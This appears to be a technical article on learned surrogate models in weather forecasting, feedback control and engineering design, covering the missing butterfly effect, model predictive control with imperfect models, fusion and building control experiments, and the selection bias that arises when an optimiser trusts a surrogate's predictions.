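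The training data also understate the extremes they contain. ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a cyclone, and its peak winds are too weak. FGN and GenCast were trained further on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, yet their wind speeds remained closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational data. Even if a loss function led a model to reproduce its training data perfectly, the model would have the same error.

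### The missing butterfly effect

Physical models show what meteorologists call the butterfly effect, in a stricter sense than the popular one. Tiny disturbances grow faster than large ones, because small eddies evolve quickly and pass their errors on to larger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes a time $\tau$ to spread from medium eddies to large ones, half that time from small to medium, and so on down. Even an infinitely small error then reaches the largest scale after

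$$\tau+\frac{\tau}{2}+\frac{\tau}{4}+\cdots=2\tau$$

More precise measurements cannot extend the forecast beyond this limit. If all errors grew at the same rate, each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by the same amount of time, without limit.

Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather behaves like the second kind of system. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They used Edward Lorenz's standard simplified equations for the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, and changed only the data. Some networks received only the slow variables and others both kinds, at three different time steps.

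The networks given only the slow variables at long time steps forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. In the networks given all the variables, tiny disturbances grew rapidly, much as they do in the real equations, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. The averaging loss cannot explain the difference, because all the networks were trained with it. The number of steps cannot explain it either, because a network given only the slow variables at the shortest time step still lacked the effect. Ensemble networks such as GenCast also lack it, although their forecasts blur very little.

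Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the result to the absence of small eddies from coarse data. A network trained on such data can learn the average influence of the small eddies on the large-scale flow without representing the eddies themselves, so it avoids the fast-growing errors that come with them. This may be a large part of why the networks forecast so well.

A second test supports this explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards and predict the past. Friction and mixing erase detail, which should make this practically impossible. A ripple of wavenumber $k$ in a substance that diffuses at rate $\kappa$ fades as $e^{-\kappa k^2t}$, so running time backwards makes it grow as $e^{+\kappa k^2t}$. The smallest ripples grow fastest, including those that are only tiny errors. Solvers that run the equations backwards fail in this way, but the network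 trained on ERA5 remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future. It had learned a smoother system than the atmosphere, in which less information is lost. When the Lorenz networks received all the variables, their backward forecasts blew up, as the physics requires.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off on real data. It has four separate networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Run alone, the 24-hour network made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, but disturbances in the 1-hour network grew more like those in physical models. This evidence is weaker than that from the Lorenz experiments because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, so more of its own errors accumulate, and because it produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not go as far as calling its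 behaviour a real butterfly effect.

In the orbit experiments of Liu and colleagues, the network with the force law made worse long forecasts than the one that fitted ellipses. The Lorenz networks show the same pattern in a chaotic system, where the networks least like the equations made the most accurate forecasts. This hardly matters for predicting next week's weather, but it matters more when a network is used to estimate how far ahead forecasts could ever reach. A network without the butterfly effect would greatly overestimate that limit.

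### Balances that the loss does not enforce

Air in a mature cyclone is close to a balance of forces. At distance $r$ from the centre, the inward push of the pressure nearly equals the sum of the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

$Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $g$ is the strength of gravity, and $f$ is the Coriolis parameter, which depends on latitude. If the wind is 60 metres per second at a distance of 50 kilometres from the centre of a tropical storm, the centrifugal term is over 20 times the Coriolis term, so the wind and the steepness of the pressure field have to match closely.

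Sun and colleagues found this balance in the ERA5 storms, as expected from a record built around a physical model. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the balance did not hold within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether the networks were trained on all the data or on data without strong storms. Only the networks trained without strong storms failed to predict Category 5 storms, so the lack of balance cannot by itself explain that failure.

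Hydrostatic balance, between the weight of air and the upward push of pressure, links temperature to height in a similar way. For dry air between pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average temperature $\bar T$,

$$Z_2-Z_1=\frac{R\,\bar T}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $R$ is the gas constant of air. Warming the lower half of the atmosphere, from 1,000 to 500 hectopascals, by one degree should make it about 20 metres thicker. GraphCast predicts temperature and height as separate outputs, and its loss scores each one separately. It can therefore predict a layer that is too warm for its thickness without any extra penalty. As with reciprocity in reflectance networks, a close fit will nearly satisfy the balance on ordinary weather, but nothing guarantees it in an unusual storm.

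Neural networks can reproduce some physical relations that their training doesn't enforce. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues tested whether forecast storms show the same relation. FGN's loss scores each variable and location separately, so it has no term for how wind and pressure vary together. After they allowed for the winds being too weak overall, both FGN and GenCast reproduced the relation found in ECMWF's operational data. This is a looser test than checking the balance of forces at each distance from the centre, since it uses only the strongest wind and the lowest pressure in each storm.

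### NeuralGCM, a solver with a learned part

A designer can guarantee some of these relations by keeping a physical solver and training a network only for what the solver leaves out. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues at Google and elsewhere did this in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024). Their model, NeuralGCM, advances the state of the atmosphere $X$ by

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\Phi(X)+\Psi_\theta(X)$$

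The solver $\Phi$ computes the large-scale motion of the air from the standard equations, including pressure, gravity and the Earth's rotation. It assumes hydrostatic balance, so the network does not have to learn it. The network $\Psi_\theta$ computes the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds and turbulence, along with heating by radiation. It works on one vertical column of air at a time, as the hand-written formulas in conventional models do. The solver handles the exchange between columns.

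Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver so that an optimiser can calculate how a change in any network weight affects the forecast many steps later. This let them train the network inside the running model by comparing multi-step forecasts with ERA5. A network trained separately might fit its own data well and still make the combined model unstable, because its training data would not include the states that the solver produces in response to the network's errors.

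NeuralGCM's forecasts for one to ten days are about as accurate as those of purely learned models, and its ensembles are competitive with ECMWF's for up to 15 days. Given sea surface temperatures, it can also run for decades and track the climate realistically. The model is only partly interpretable, because anyone can inspect the equations in $\Phi$, but $\Psi_\theta$ is a black box that represents the processes meteorologists understand least.

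A model that keeps the solver still has the problems that come from its training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that NeuralGCM also lacks the butterfly effect, which fits their view that coarse training data cause the problem. Kochkov and colleagues found that the model does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's, presumably because the network has no examples of how clouds behave in them. For weather extremes, KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, suggests combining hybrid models with training data that include simulated extreme events. Simulated storms could fill the gap that Sun and colleagues created in their experiment, but a network would then learn about the most dangerous storms from a physical model and inherit any errors in how that model simulates them.

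## Why feedback control can work with a black-box model

Errors build up in a ten-day weather rollout because nothing corrects them along the way. A controller can limit this buildup by measuring the system after each action and starting its next prediction from the real state. Engineers call this feedback, and with it a mediocre surrogate can be good enough for control.

### Planning, acting and measuring again

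Model predictive control (MPC) is the most direct way to combine feedback with a surrogate. Let $x_k$ be the system's state at step $k$, such as a room's temperature, and $u_k$ the controller's input, such as the heater setting. The surrogate $\hat F$ predicts the next state, $\hat x_{k+1}=\hat F(\hat x_k,u_k)$. The engineer chooses a target $x^*$ and a cost, which the controller tries to make as small as possible over the next $m$ steps:

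$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\Big[q\,(\hat x_{k+1}-x^*)^2+r\,u_k^2+s\,(u_k-u_{k-1})^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, the second penalises effort, and the third penalises abrupt changes of input. The weights $q$, $r$ and $s$ set their relative importance, and $m$ is the planning horizon. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton, 2017) uses a cost function of this kind and adds hard limits. In one example, which controls predator and prey populations, the plan must never let the number of predators fall below ten.

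The controller then repeats the same loop:

1. It measures the present state.
2. An optimiser proposes a sequence of $m$ inputs, and the surrogate predicts the states that would follow.
3. The optimiser adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost stops falling.
4. The controller carries out the first input only and discards the rest of the plan.
5. It measures the new state and plans again.

*Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies this loop to heating and cooling. A neural surrogate predicts how a building will respond to a series of thermostat settings, and the controller applies the first setting. EnergyPlus, a physics simulator standing in for the building, then returns the new conditions. The optimiser may need many predictions for each plan, so the surrogate has to be fast.

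A longer horizon lets the controller account for delayed effects, such as the benefit of warming a heavy building before a cold morning. But the plan then depends on later predictions, which are usually less accurate, and takes longer to compute.

### A wrong model that controls well

Consider a system that should stay at zero. Left alone, it moves 20 per cent further away at each step, and one unit of input shifts it by one unit:

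$$x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k+u_k$$

Both coefficients in the surrogate are wrong:

$$\hat x_{k+1}=1.0\,x_k+0.8\,u_k$$

The surrogate does not capture the most important fact about the system, its instability. Without intervention, a state of 100 would grow to 619 in ten steps, while the surrogate predicts that it would stay at 100.

Suppose the controller plans one step ahead, with no penalty on control effort. The best plan makes the predicted next state zero, which requires $u_k=-1.25\,x_k$. Starting from 100, the controller applies −125. The surrogate predicts 0, but the real state becomes $120-125=-5$. The controller measures this, applies 6.25 and brings the state to 0.25. Each step reduces the error to a twentieth of its previous size.

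Without the second measurement, the controller would treat the state as zero and do nothing more. The leftover −5 would grow by 20 per cent a step, to −6, then −7.2, and after another 17 steps the system would be further from zero than when it started.

The surrogate could be much worse than this. If its input coefficient is $\hat b$ and the 1.0 stays fixed, the plan is $u_k=-x_k/\hat b$, and the real system follows

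$$x_{k+1}=\Big(1.2-\frac{1}{\hat b}\Big)x_k$$

The state shrinks towards zero if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which happens whenever $\hat b$ is between about 0.45 and 5 (the true value is 1).

| Input coefficient in the surrogate | Multiplier per step | Next three states, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.3 | −130, 169, −220 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −80, 64, −51 |
| 0.8 | −0.05 | −5, 0.25, −0.01 |
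| 4 | 0.95 | 95, 90, 86 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 103, 107, 110 |
| −0.8 | 2.45 | 245, 600, 1,471 |

The surrogate must get the sign and rough size of an action's effect right, but it need not contain the mechanism behind that effect. The controller overcorrects if the surrogate underestimates the effect and corrects too little if the surrogate overestimates it. If the sign is wrong, the controller does more harm than no control. These requirements are harder to meet with many inputs and outputs, because the surrogate has to be roughly right about every combination of inputs that the controller uses.

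### When a black box is good enough

The example also shows that control depends heavily on frequent measurement. If the controller measured only every 17th step, the state would go from 100 to −92 between measurements, and control would barely work. If it measured every 18th step, the state would reach −111 and be further from zero at each successive measurement. Late measurements are even worse. If the controller treated the previous step's measurement as the current one, the state would swing back and forth, and the swings would grow by about 12 per cent a step. Even with a perfect surrogate, control would fail in this case, with swings growing by about 10 per cent a step.

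Short planning horizons help because a surrogate can be accurate for a moment and useless soon afterwards. Kaiser and colleagues tested this on Lorenz's three-variable equations for convection, a standard example of chaos, with a controller that planned only 0.1 time units ahead. To their surprise, the controller held the system at an unstable balance point using a linear model that predicted the system poorly. This probably worked because any smooth system is nearly linear close to such a point, so the model was good enough there. In the predator and prey example, they also found that control suffered less than long-range prediction when the surrogate had little training data.

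Errors must also be recoverable. Suppose the actuator in the numerical example has a maximum output of 15. From a state of 60, maximum output brings the system to 57, and the controller can continue from there. From 100, the state rises to 105 even at maximum output, and the controller can't bring it back. The limit is 75, so a surrogate whose errors might carry the state past 75 is unsafe however often the controller measures.

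Feedback corrects the state but does not fix the surrogate's mistakes. If a constant push of 10 acts on the example system and the surrogate omits it, the state settles at about 9.5 instead of zero. Engineers often deal with this by adding up the state's past errors, so that a small but persistent error eventually produces a larger correction.

A surrogate is also more likely to get the sign and size of an action's effect right within its training distribution. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a cooling controller inside a neural surrogate of a real building. The surrogate's data came from before 15 January 2025, when the people in the building supplied the internal heat. The source of heat then changed, and on 11 February the controller kept cooling a space that had not reached its upper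 temperature limit. The researchers retrained both the surrogate and the controller on about a month of newer data. The weather on 11 March was much warmer than on any day in that data, and the new controller shut the cooling off when it should have been running. The controller had current temperature readings on both days but responded to them wrongly.

The last condition is a cost function that depends on only a few outputs. *Numerical Approach for On-the-Fly Active Flow Control via Flow Map Learning Method* (2026) uses MPC to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Its surrogate predicts a few quantities of interest rather than the whole flow, so it has to predict far less than GraphCast does. The researchers tested the controller on a Navier–Stokes simulation instead of a real flow.

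### Models that preserve only what decisions need

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what a model can get wrong without affecting decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by trying to earn as much reward as possible. The reward can simply be the negative of a cost. To plan with a model, the program uses a value function $v$, which estimates the total future reward from each state, and improves it with the Bellman update:

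$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the next state according to the model. The factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

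For instance, a model might predict that an eddy will pass to the left of an object when it will pass to the right. If both outcomes have the same value, the mistake doesn't change any decision. Similarly, Wentworth's boxes with three and five gears are equivalent for anyone who only wants to turn the wheel.

Grimm and colleagues also calculated how much freedom this leaves. For a system with 100 states and 4 actions, specifying the probability of every transition takes 39,600 independent numbers. If the model must give correct updates for all the actions and ten independent value functions, up to 36,000 of those numbers are still undetermined. With 100 independent value functions, only the true probabilities meet the requirement. A controller with one fixed goal therefore doesn't need a fully accurate model, unlike one that must be ready for any goal.

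Conventional training tries to fit all the transitions, so a model with limited capacity has to compromise among them. Grimm and colleagues proved that the best-fitting model may not be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists. In small test problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, training for value equivalence generally produced better policies than fitting the transitions, especially when the models were small. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle underlies MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and other games, which plans with a learned model. The drawback is that the model is tied to its task. If an engineer switches from rewarding low drag to rewarding low noise, the old model may no longer lead to good decisions.

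Two models with similar average error can also differ greatly in usefulness. Nunley (2026), in *Neural Fields as World Models*, trained policies to catch a falling ball with a simulated two-jointed arm. Each policy learned entirely inside one of two frozen neural models and was then tested in the original physics simulation. One model kept the layout of the picture and passed information only between nearby points, while the other compressed each picture into 32 numbers. The two models had comparable prediction losses, but policies trained in the first caught the ball 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for those trained in the second. Policies trained directly in the simulation caught it 89.0 per cent of the time. In a separate test with a ball in flight, a model of the second type made the predicted ball jump more than three pixels in a single step in 15.4 per cent of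 sequences, and the model that kept the spatial layout never did. Such jumps may add little to the average error but still mislead a policy about where to move the arm.

### Sparse and neural models in the same controller

Kaiser and colleagues put several kinds of surrogate into the same model predictive control loop, including a small neural network and SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which builds an equation by choosing a few terms from a list of candidates. All four systems were simulated, but each controller planned with its learned surrogate.

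| Simulated system | Controller with SINDy | Controller with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 14 measurements were enough to beat the best network | Best result with 1,000 measurements; planning took 37 times as long |
| Lorenz's chaotic equations | Nearly optimal with 8 noisy measurements | Similar control with enough data; planning took 21 times as long |
| F-8 fighter aircraft | Followed the commanded angle after training on 10,000 measurements | Needed 250,000 measurements to do well enough |
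| HIV infection and treatment | Brought about a lasting immune response | Failed, although it had more data |

The result with eight measurements came from the most accurate of 50 models, each trained with different random noise, so an engineer with only one set of eight might do worse. The comparison also favours SINDy because all four systems obey equations with a few polynomial terms, the kind it searches for. In the predator and prey example, SINDy recovered the true equations almost exactly. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be more suitable when the form of the equations changes from one region to another.

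The HIV case is the clearest failure of a neural surrogate in these tests. Success required alternating between treatment and no treatment, but the controller using the network applied treatment constantly. The reported network was a weak competitor because it had only linear units, acting on the logarithms of the data. However, Kaiser and colleagues also tried other types of unit, up to three layers and about 600 starting conditions, with little improvement. The controller measured the patient only once a week, which probably made it harder for feedback to compensate for a poor model. SINDy succeeded even with only three of the five variables, and so did a linear model that also received earlier states and inputs.

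MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step. Reinforcement learning can do most of that computation in advance by training a policy inside the surrogate. *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025) does this with SINDy surrogates. The method trains a neural policy in the surrogate for a while, tries it in the full simulation, adds the new data, refits the surrogate and repeats. Across five simulated tasks, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer interactions with the full simulation than standard reinforcement learning.

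For a three-dimensional wing section hit by a gust, one step of the flow simulation took about 45 seconds on four graphics processors, while a step of the surrogate took 1 to 4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Training took 14 hours instead of 185 to reach the same typical performance. The SINDy-RL policy reduced the gust's peak disturbance to lift by 20.1 per cent and to drag by 7.0 per cent. The best policy trained directly in the flow simulation reduced the lift disturbance by 14.3 per cent but increased the drag disturbance by 5.7 per cent.

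The surrogates were polynomial equations that people could read, but none of the five systems actually follows such an equation. For the wing, the surrogate tracked a few combinations of 318 sensor readings. Refitting the surrogates to new measurements made up for much of their inaccuracy. In a task that used a rotating cylinder to reduce drag, the first surrogate's predicted reward tended to rise when the real reward fell, and later data corrected this. Refitting is therefore a second, slower form of feedback, in which new measurements correct the model as well as the state.

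Zolman and colleagues tested neural surrogates in the same role on only one task, swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it. Two methods that used neural surrogates failed to learn the task from the available data, though Zolman and colleagues suspect that much more data would have helped. SINDy-RL was not always reliable either. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that a policy for the cylinder reduced drag by 8.7 per cent after 4,600 interactions, close to the 8.9 per cent that the best directly trained policy achieved after 100,000. But the worst quarter of the SINDy-RL policies performed poorly, partly because some surrogates diverged early in training and gave misleading rewards.

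Zolman and colleagues also replaced trained neural policies with short formulas. For a flow past three cylinders, a formula with 66 terms replaced a network with over 5,000 parameters, and it kept the wake steadier than the network did at Reynolds numbers up to 3.5 times the training value. For the single cylinder, however, the formula reduced drag by only 3.7 per cent, against 8.7 per cent for the network. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and the other, which a smooth polynomial approximates poorly.

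Some researchers train controllers without a surrogate. *Active Control of Turbulent Airfoil Flows Using Adjoint-based Deep Learning* (2025) trains neural controllers through the flow solver itself by calculating how each controller weight affects the simulated flow. The Reynolds number was 50,000, compared with 1,000 for Zolman's wing. Controllers trained on two-dimensional flows also worked in three dimensions.

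### Experiments on fusion plasmas and buildings

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Reinforcement learning first succeeded in tokamaks at controlling the plasma's shape, using policies trained in physics simulators. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the same approach, with a simulator called NSFsim, for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Temperature and rotation inside the plasma are harder to control because physics simulators do not predict them reliably, so in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained their policy entirely in a neural surrogate, itself trained on about 16,000 past DIII-D experiments. They also tried model predictive control (MPC), but it worked only with settings that required too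 much computation for live use.

The surrogate was a set of 25 recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Each training run used one of the 25, chosen at random, so the policy had to work with all of them and could not rely on the errors of one. Two plasmas can look alike at one moment and then develop differently, so the policy also received a summary of the surrogates' memory. Adding this summary improved the policy's scores in tests with the original surrogates and with a separate transformer surrogate.

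The quality of the live measurements mattered more, because feedback can correct a surrogate's errors only if the controller can interpret its measurements. The surrogate was trained on smooth data reconstructed after each experiment, while a working controller receives rougher estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained another network to turn the smooth data into realistic live readings, which they used to train the policy. In a test of rotation control with such readings, the policy's penalty was 405 if it had been trained on them and 1,032 if it had not.

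Sonker and colleagues then ran the policy twice on the real tokamak. In the rotation experiment, the typical error was 27 kilometres per second, against an average target of 139. In the temperature experiment, it was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, against an average target of 1.40, and the plasma was mostly too hot. The temperature was already rising sharply when the controller took over, which made the task harder. They present the runs as demonstrations. The runs show that a policy trained only in a black-box surrogate can operate a real fusion experiment, but temperature control was poor, and no other controller ran under the same conditions for comparison.

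Buildings are relatively easy to control with a black-box model because their temperatures usually change slowly, sensors can measure them every few minutes, and a mistake normally just wastes some energy or makes occupants less comfortable. *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (2025), a review, describes a long-term experiment with a learned model designed to be physically consistent. Energy savings were 57 per cent with model predictive control and 31 per cent with reinforcement learning. Such percentages depend heavily on how wasteful the previous controller was.

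Even in buildings, some surrogates control poorly despite feedback. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares a plain neural network with three methods that keep a simple thermal model, in which walls resist the flow of heat and rooms store it. The controllers that used thermal models all needed little heating and caused little discomfort. In most of the buildings, the controller with the plain network used a lot of heating and still left the temperature far outside the comfortable range.

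## Where black-box surrogates are unsafe for control and design

A controller can correct some of a surrogate's errors by measuring often, but it chooses each action by comparing the surrogate's predictions, which favours actions whose results the surrogate overestimates. Searching for a new design with a surrogate creates the same bias, and engineers may have no measurements to correct the surrogate's errors until they have built the design.

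### Why the best prediction is usually too good

Suppose five wings each have a true lift-to-drag ratio of 20, and a surrogate estimates those ratios with random errors that average zero.

| Wing | True ratio | Surrogate's error | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +0.3 | 20.3 |
| B | 20 | −1.1 | 18.9 |
| C | 20 | +1.4 | 21.4 |
| D | 20 | −0.6 | 19.4 |
| E | 20 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

Because the wings are all equally good, the one with the highest prediction is the one with the largest positive error, so an optimiser chooses wing C. Once built, it performs 1.4 below the surrogate's prediction. The average shortfall grows as the optimiser searches more equally good wings. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.2 with 5 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000.

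Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this inflation a "selection tax". They prove that with $N$ candidates it averages at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ if the errors average zero and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Real designs differ in quality, so part of the chosen design's lead is usually real. If the true values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors are independent of them, the real share of the lead is on average

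$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the errors are half as large as the true differences between designs, four fifths of the best-looking design's predicted lead is real, and the search is worth doing. The danger is greater when errors are uneven, as they tend to be because surrogates are usually less accurate far from their training data. If an optimiser compares a thousand designs near the training data, with typical errors of 0.1, and twenty far from it, with typical errors of 2, it will almost always choose one of the twenty, even when all the designs are equally good.

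A good average score does not rule this out. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have a nearly perfect $R^2$ and still select the worst candidate, because it only has to be badly wrong about that one. They also ran searches on machine-learning design tasks where they knew every candidate's true value. In one setting, the rank correlation between a surrogate's $R^2$ and the loss from using the candidate it selected was only 0.33. The proof applies to any subject, though the searches did not involve physical designs.

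### A search for better wings

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *WingBench*, using aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. Their neural surrogate scored a wing in about a second, while a flow simulation took about 30 processor-core hours. Each search could use 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 simulations. Yang and colleagues ran three versions of one optimiser, with ten searches at each of three loads.

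| How the optimiser used simulation results | Searches that ended with a valid wing (low, medium, high load) | Average lift-to-drag ratio of valid wings, medium load |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: it tested the surrogate's 32 favourites | 0, 4, 5 | about 33.2 |
| To choose which saved design to test next | 0, 4, 5 | about 33.2 |
| To change the new designs it generated | 6, 10, 10 | 33.0 |

A wing counted as invalid if the software could not build a grid for it or the flow simulation did not finish properly, which does not prove that the wing could not fly. The surrogate was trained only on successful simulations, so it often predicted high scores for shapes that the simulation could not handle. The wings it scored highest were excellent when the simulation worked, so it contained useful information about good wings. Reordering a fixed list of its highest-scoring wings did not help, because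 many had the same fault.

Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which simulations would fail. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data but between 0.41 and 0.75 on the optimisers' proposals. A warning system can therefore lose accuracy along with the surrogate when the optimiser moves away from the data that trained both.

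Other designers have found that surrogates overestimated performance itself. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) reports that, for an electronic power module, predictions were about a quarter too optimistic for the designs chosen for the lowest ceramic stress, which lay at the edges of the allowed range. Two rounds of new simulations near the chosen designs removed most of the error for the best compromises, but the search never found a design with lower ceramic stress than the best in the original data. *HFORD* (2026), on components for millimetre-wave chips, describes an "optimization illusion", in which a search ends with a predicted error near zero but the design fails when checked with the solver, even though the surrogate did well on held-back cases.

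### When better prediction does not mean better control

In control, the mismatch begins in training. An engineer usually fits a surrogate to predict the next state and then uses it to earn reward:

$$\text{training: }\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad\text{control: }\max_{a}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the surrogate gives to the next state. The reward $r$ does not appear in the first expression. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. One cause is the compromise that Grimm and colleagues described. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a small image model may learn to predict the background, which covers most of the pixels, and neglect a small moving object that the controller needs to track.

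Lambert and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with control performance for 1,000 surrogates of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 surrogates of a simulated running robot. Controllers tended to earn more reward when their surrogates were more accurate on data from expert runs, but reward had no clear relation to accuracy on data covering the whole range of states. They also tested the pole controller throughout the surrogate's training. Its reward peaked and then fell while the surrogate's error on held-out data was still slowly falling.

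In another test, they searched for a surrogate that predicted well but controlled badly. They started from one that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum, and altered only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its weights. The reward fell to 98, while the prediction score rose slightly. The altered surrogate led to nearly the same plans except at one moment, when a small change in its predictions produced a very different action. This shows that such surrogates exist near good ones, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The scatter among the 1,000 ordinary surrogates is better evidence of how much the mismatch matters in practice.

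One partial remedy is to give more weight to training errors near the best path through the task. This helped Lambert and colleagues' pole controller when data were scarce, but an engineer seldom knows the best path in advance. Training only on points very close to that path made control worse, because the surrogate was unreliable after small departures from it. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead train the surrogate and the policy towards a single shared objective. They point out that training may otherwise steer the policy towards the few states where a generally accurate surrogate is wrong.

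### Where measuring again does not help

Sometimes a measurement comes too late, is wrong, or reveals a mistake that no action can fix. Knowing the mechanism can then replace some of the missing data.

Irreversible damage leaves nothing to correct. Suppose that a controller has only ever run a steel pressure vessel at up to 20 bar. Its surrogate has no examples of the wall giving way, and the first one would be an accident. A thin cylinder of radius $R$ and wall thickness $t$, made of steel that yields at stress $\sigma_y$, begins to deform permanently at a pressure of

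$$p_{\max}=\frac{\sigma_y\,t}{R}$$

For a radius of half a metre, a 10-millimetre wall and a yield stress of 250 megapascals, the limit is 50 bar. It holds far outside the operating data, but only if the inputs are right. If rust has thinned the wall to 6 millimetres, the limit falls to 30 bar.

A rare fault can make feedback harmful. If the thermometer in a hot-water tank sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps heating. A 2-kilowatt heater should warm 100 litres of water by nearly 3 degrees in ten minutes, so an engineer who sees no such rise can tell that something has failed. If the heater is drawing its normal current, the thermometer is probably at fault. A black-box surrogate might also flag the unexpected reading, but without examples of each fault it has no basis for distinguishing a broken thermometer from a broken heater. Those examples are scarce, just as Category 5 storms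 were missing from some of FourCastNet's training data.

When equipment changes, engineers can use a mechanistic model to identify which numbers to update. If operators run a pump 20 per cent faster, standard scaling rules predict about 20 per cent more flow, 44 per cent more pressure and 73 per cent more power. A network trained at one speed needs data from the new speed, which operators can collect only by running the pump with a wrong model for a while. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable when the task stays the same but becomes critical when the environment changes.

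The delay between a control action and its effect can also change. At a flow of half a litre per second, hot water takes 100 seconds to pass through a 50-litre pipe. If the flow halves, it takes 200 seconds. A controller that has learned the 100-second delay detects no response at that point and adds more heat, so the water later arrives too hot. Someone who knows the pipe's volume can calculate the new delay from the flow before any measurement arrives late.

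For a one-off design such as a bridge or a large turbine, the first real measurement comes after most of the money has gone. Physical limits can expose some errors earlier. If a wind turbine slows the air by a fraction $a$ by the time it reaches the rotor, the share of the wind's power that it captures is

$$C_P=4a(1-a)^2\le\frac{16}{27}\approx0.593$$

An open rotor can extract at most about 0.59 of the wind's kinetic power, which is known as the Betz limit. If an optimiser finds a rotor with a predicted share of 0.65, the surrogate is wrong. But a rotor with a predicted share of 0.50 and a true share of 0.42 passes this test, so checking against the limit cannot replace a detailed simulation.

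### Testing what the optimiser chooses

The simplest safeguard for design is to let the surrogate propose candidates but accept one only after testing it in a real experiment or a trusted simulation. Ma and Zhao prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste tests but cannot make conclusions wrong beyond the tests' own statistical error. The guarantee disappears if predictions count as measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which such a procedure certifies the worse of two candidates every time, because it checks the model's predictions against more predictions from the same model.

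When there are too many decisions to test each one, engineers can test a sample, but a random sample can miss errors that the optimiser finds. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one design in a thousand. A random test of 100 designs would probably include no such design, but a pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the optimiser may well choose it. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend repeating the selection many times and testing only the design chosen each time. If 59 chosen designs in a row pass, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty designs chosen this way would fail. This confidence applies only to that trained surrogate and that source of candidates, so engineers need to test again if either changes.

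### Uncertainty estimates

A surrogate can also estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues did this in *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification* for the system that keeps oxygen low in aircraft fuel tanks. Certifying the system involves simulating more than 10,000 flights to estimate how often the tanks could ignite.

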